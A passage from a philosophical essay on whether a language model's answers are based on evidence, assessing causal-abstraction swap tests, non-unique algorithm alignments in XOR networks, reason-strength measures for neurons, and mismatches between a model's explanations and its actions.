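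A language model can also receive its rule in the prompt. Suppose the rule in one prompt is that infection requires both tests to be positive, and the rule in another is that one positive test is enough. If the tester copies the state that carries the rule from the run on the second prompt into the run on the first, the model's answer for a patient with one positive result should change from "not infected" to "infected". This state has the role that Ye describes, since the results trigger the answer and the state determines which answer they trigger.

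But playing this role may not be enough. A thermostat's setting determines which temperatures switch on the heating, yet nobody thinks the thermostat takes the temperature to support a conclusion. A better candidate would also affect what the model says about the strength of the evidence, how confident it is, and how it responds when someone disputes the rule. Swaps could test for each of these effects. But further swaps are unlikely to settle whether a state with all of them amounts to taking the results as support, because that is a question about belief.

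Requiring such a state at every step would lead to a regress. Let *T* stand for "two positive results support the answer 'infected'". Once *T* is in the causal model, some rule combines *S* and *T* to give the answer. If the network must also represent that *S* and *T* together support the answer, we need another variable and another rule. A finite network has to apply some rule that it doesn't represent, so a tester would have to exempt at least one step, as Ye exempts basic rules.

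Blake-Turner discusses two philosophers who avoid a separate causal step in different ways. For Kieran Setiya, believing *p* on the basis of *q* is just believing *p* and believing that *q* is evidence for *p*. If so, swaps are largely irrelevant to basing. Suppose a network represents both test results and represents them as evidence of infection, but gets its answer by repeating the doctor's guess. Setiya's account would count the answer as based on the results, even though changing them would not change it. Anyone who thinks this network ignores the evidence has a reason to reject the account.

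Ram Neta replies that having the concept of evidence already requires a capacity to move causally from some mental states to others. Blake-Turner points out that a general capacity doesn't require a causal link in each case. Neta himself proposes a special kind of representation, which a person can have only if she manifests a disposition to let the reason guide her. On that view, the tester would not look for a separate variable like *T*, and the evidence would be much the same as for Turri's habits.

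| Account | What a pass can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| McCain | The results made a difference and would be enough without the other influences tested | Whether they are direct causes, and whether they justify the answer |
| Turri | The network has a stable habit of moving from such results to such answers | Whether this answer manifests the habit |
| Blake-Turner's disposition to treat something as a reason | The same, and a response to doubts if the tester includes them | Doubts that the tester did not include |
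| Ye | A state determines which answer the results produce | Whether that state is a view about support |
| Setiya | Little, because basing needs no causal link | Whether the network has the two beliefs |

### Several algorithms in one network

Premise 4 is doubtful if the network matches several algorithms equally well. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on XOR, the task of saying whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. For each of two algorithms, they searched for every way of matching its intermediate steps to groups of neurons. They found 159 alignments with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm. They used no rotations or non-linear maps, so restricting the map doesn't guarantee a unique answer.

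When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect alignments rose from 8 to 3,700. Less than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one. Looking for parts of the network that could do the task alone did not single out one interpretation either, because they found 85 such parts in the first network, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

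Apart from small random noise, XOR has only four inputs, so swaps can't rule out many explanations. The number fell when the networks had to learn up to four logical functions at once, which suggests that richer tasks constrain the explanation more. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that large language models may behave differently, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

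Testing more inputs does not always rule out a wrong description of a network's steps. Suppose a layer has three neurons that hold *X*, *Y* and *Z*, and the output adds them together. To test for *X* + *Y*, a tester replaces the base input's value along the direction halfway between the first two neurons with the source input's value. With the base 1, 2, 3 and the source 4, 5, 7, this adds 3 to each of those neurons and changes the output from 6 to 12, as predicted. The direction halfway between the last two neurons passes for *Y* + *Z* in the same way, by adding 3.5 to each and giving 13, and the direction halfway between the first and third passes for *X* + *Z*. With these rotated directions, all three orders of addition pass on every possible pair of inputs, even though the network adds all three numbers in a single step.

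Méloux and colleagues discuss two responses. A pragmatist can accept several explanations as long as they predict the network's behaviour and help us control it. Someone who wants a single explanation can impose stricter conditions, such as accounting for every part of the network or justifying its omission. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity can decide, since one extra step is a poor reason to reject an explanation. The stricter conditions don't separate the three orders of addition either. Once *X* + *Y* and *Z* are accounted for, all that remains is the difference between the first two neurons, which has no effect on the output.

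We can often answer a question about basing without identifying a unique algorithm. Whichever two of the three numbers are added first, the answer depends on all three and nothing else, and the method is a correct way to add. So we can say that the network bases its answer on the three numbers without saying which two it adds first. We can then weaken Premise 4 to require only that the network reach its answer by steps common to all the models that pass.

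This solution fails if a deviant model also passes. Ordinary answers can rule out many deviant models. For example, the answer to an urgent report with a negative result can rule out a model that relies on the word "urgent". But ordinary answers can't rule out a deviant model that agrees with the good one on every ordinary input. If every prompt includes a correct hint, for instance, solving the problem and copying the hint give the same answers. If both models pass under equally restricted maps, the tester has no grounds for choosing the good one.

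### Which level of detail counts

The causal path can also be deviant inside a step that the high-level model treats as a single unit. A tester who shares McCain's view of Sally's strange neural pathway can stop once the variables for the evidence and the conclusion behave correctly, but one who shares Turri's view has a reason to examine the inside of that step.

The theory of causation doesn't settle the matter. In *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, Franklin-Hall (2016) examines whether interventionists can say why some high-level explanations are better than more detailed ones. She argues that requiring the causes in an explanation to cover all the causal possibilities favours explanations so general that they are nearly empty. The trivial model of addition, which contains only the full sum, is nearly empty in this way. She also argues that balancing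 coverage against stability doesn't produce the explanations that scientists give.

Michael Strevens objects that if causation depends on the chosen variables, it depends on the investigator's perspective. McCain replies in *Interventionism Defended* that adding variables describes the same phenomenon in more detail and doesn't change what happens in the world. This is a good defence of causation in general, but not of the verdicts about basing. McCain's account makes basing depend on whether *R*1 is a direct cause, and including *S* changes that even though the network stays the same.

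A practical rule is to add detail to the description wherever something irrelevant could have an influence. If the tester splits *S* into smaller parts and each part responds only to the test results, the original description was detailed enough for this purpose. If one part also responds to the patient's name, the original description was too coarse. An oddity that can't affect the questions being asked, such as Llama's use of cycles to add months, doesn't need this detail.

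### Where the standard of good reasoning comes from

Swaps show that a network follows a rule, but not that the rule is good. A network that answers "infected" when either test is positive can also pass perfectly if the high-level model contains that rule.

Even the rule that requires two positive results is good only if the infection is common enough. Suppose each test detects 90% of infections and wrongly gives a positive result for 10% of healthy people, and that the errors are independent. Each positive result multiplies the odds of infection by 9, so two multiply them by 81. If 20% of patients have the infection, the odds rise from 1 in 4 to about 20 to 1, a probability of 95%. If only 1% have it, the same two results give a probability of 45%, and the answer "infected" is more likely wrong than right. A network that follows this rule therefore reasons well in a hospital with the first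 infection rate and badly in one with the second, even though its activations are the same and the swaps succeed in both.

So premise 1 needs support from the field the question belongs to, such as medicine or logic. That support is easy to find for addition but hard to find for a verdict in a criminal trial, where experts may disagree about how much a piece of evidence shows. Causal abstraction can still help by replacing a vague question about the network's reasoning with an explicit rule that experts can assess.

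A standard might also come from the larger system's tendency to correct mistakes, which Geiger, Harding and Icard describe as a pull towards the simpler algorithm. Training could correct mistakes, but only if it includes cases that reveal them. If every urgent report in the training data has two positive results, training won't lead the network to stop using the word.

A bad rule doesn't always prevent basing. Mr. Lacy bases his prediction about the Spurs on his two premises, although he uses a terrible rule. The argument's premise 1 is needed to show that the evidence produced the answer in a way that would justify it. At least on Turri's account, the tester can drop the requirement that the rule be good if the aim is only to show that the answer rests on the evidence.

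### Could good reasoning fail the test?

Sutter and colleagues hold that matching an algorithm under intervention is necessary, though not sufficient, for a feature inside a network to be faithful to that algorithm. But a network can reason well and still fail a particular test, because the tester may have written down the wrong algorithm. For example, a network that adds *Y* and *Z* first can fail the test for *X* + *Y* even though its answers are just as good.

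Llama's addition may be a real example. Researchers who used rotations to search for a carry may have failed because Llama doesn't use one. A system could estimate a sum roughly, work out its last digit exactly, and choose the number that fits both. For 27 + 64, an estimate between 87 and 95 and a last digit of 1 leave only 91. This method is sound, and none of its states needs to represent a carry.

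A good algorithm can also fail the test because the map is too restricted to find a curved representation, or because a second copy of a variable keeps the answer unchanged after the intervention. And a network may reason badly about some reports but not this one. A low average score therefore doesn't show that a given answer lacks a proper basis.

A failure is more damaging when the tester can't explain it by saying that the network uses a different good algorithm. Suppose the source differs from the base only by including the word "urgent", and moving a state from the source into the base run changes the answer. Under every good algorithm for the task, the answer would stay the same. If adding "urgent" to the base in an ordinary run also changes the answer, the swap did not create the fault.

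### Bad explanations and successful actions

Chacón Sartori argues that language models lack proper basing, citing mismatches between the model's actions and its explanations in the two tuning tasks. In the compiler task, its actions succeeded 72% of the time and its explanations 41%. In the other task, the rates were 60% and 90%. Chacón Sartori concludes that correct actions do not result from correct explanations in either case.

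In one compiler experiment, the model recommended vectorisation, which processes several values at once, and predicted that it would reduce cache misses, which are failed attempts to find data in fast memory. The program ran up to 1.3% faster, but the cache miss rate stayed at about 22.2%. In one training run, the model correctly attributed unstable gradients to a change of training method and limited the size of the gradients in response. The validation error then rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

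Neither case shows a lack of basing. The model may have recommended vectorisation because it computed that this would reduce cache misses. The explanation would then be false but still the basis of the recommendation, just as a doctor can prescribe an effective drug because of a mistaken theory. Likewise, limiting the gradients is a natural response to unstable gradients, and a remedy based on a correct diagnosis can still fail. The percentages compare explanations and actions with what happened in the computer, so they don't measure whether the explanation led to the action.

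Chacón Sartori's own classification allows this reply. It includes the skilled craftsman who acts on experience he can't put into words, so a poor explanation is compatible with basing. Chacón Sartori answers that the craftsman stays silent, while a language model always produces a fluent explanation. But people also give fluent, invented reasons for their choices, as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson found in 1977, and we don't conclude that those choices had no basis.

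The argument does show that we shouldn't infer an action's basis from the explanation that comes with it. Chacón Sartori also reports that the model got worse with longer feedback, which is some evidence that it did not build on that feedback. A swap would test the link between diagnosis and recommendation more directly. The tester could take the state that carries the diagnosis "too many cache misses" from one run and put it into another run where the model had diagnosed a different problem. If the recommendation changes to suit the new diagnosis, the model bases its recommendations on its diagnoses, whether or not they are true.

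### Neurons as reasons

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, measure what each neuron is a reason for. They start with a set of possible situations, such as images with their correct labels, and a probability for each. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. To find how strongly a neuron supports a proposition *A*, they multiply the probability of each situation by *e* raised to the neuron's activation there, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. The strength is

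½ log (new odds of *A* / old odds of *A*).

A neuron supports *A* if the number is positive and counts against it if the number is negative. One neuron can support several propositions, and the activations of a group are added together.

If the four ordinary reports are equally likely, the state *Z* of the original, faulty lab-report network supports "both results are positive" with a strength of 0.50, the same as *S*. If half of all reports contain "urgent", independently of the results, the strength for *Z* falls to 0.19. *Z* then also supports "the report contains 'urgent'" with a strength of 0.32, whereas the strength for *S* is 0.

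Hornischer and Leitgeb tested their interpretations on a network that recognises handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy. For images of a given digit, they took the 20 neurons in a hidden layer that counted most strongly against that digit and moved their activations far from their current values. For every digit except 1, the network always changed its answer. Getting the network to classify images of other digits as a chosen digit was harder, and worked about 60% of the time for seven of the ten digits.

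These interventions show that the neurons affect the answer roughly as their strengths suggest. They are weaker evidence about the route than swaps are, because the new activations don't come from real inputs and, in the easier experiment, any wrong digit counts as a success. The strengths are not causal. If a network computed *S* but copied the doctor's guess as its answer, *S* would still support "both results are positive" with a strength of 0.50. *S* would then be a reason the network has but doesn't use, like the evidence Miss Not heard in court.

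Hornischer and Leitgeb also ask whether a network's reasons are correct, which swaps can't show. They check whether images that are similar in the data also produce similar patterns of activation. This standard comes from outside the network, but it is only as reliable as the data. If "urgent" always accompanies an infection in the data, a neuron that responds to the word will seem to have the right structure.

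The strengths are most useful before the swaps, for finding irrelevant influences to test. In the lab report, the strength of *Z* for "urgent" is 0.32 however rare the word is, because the formula compares the new odds with the old ones, but IIA barely falls when the word is rare. A tester who computed strengths for every word in a large collection of reports could therefore notice "urgent" without suspecting it beforehand, as long as the word occurred often enough to give a reliable estimate.
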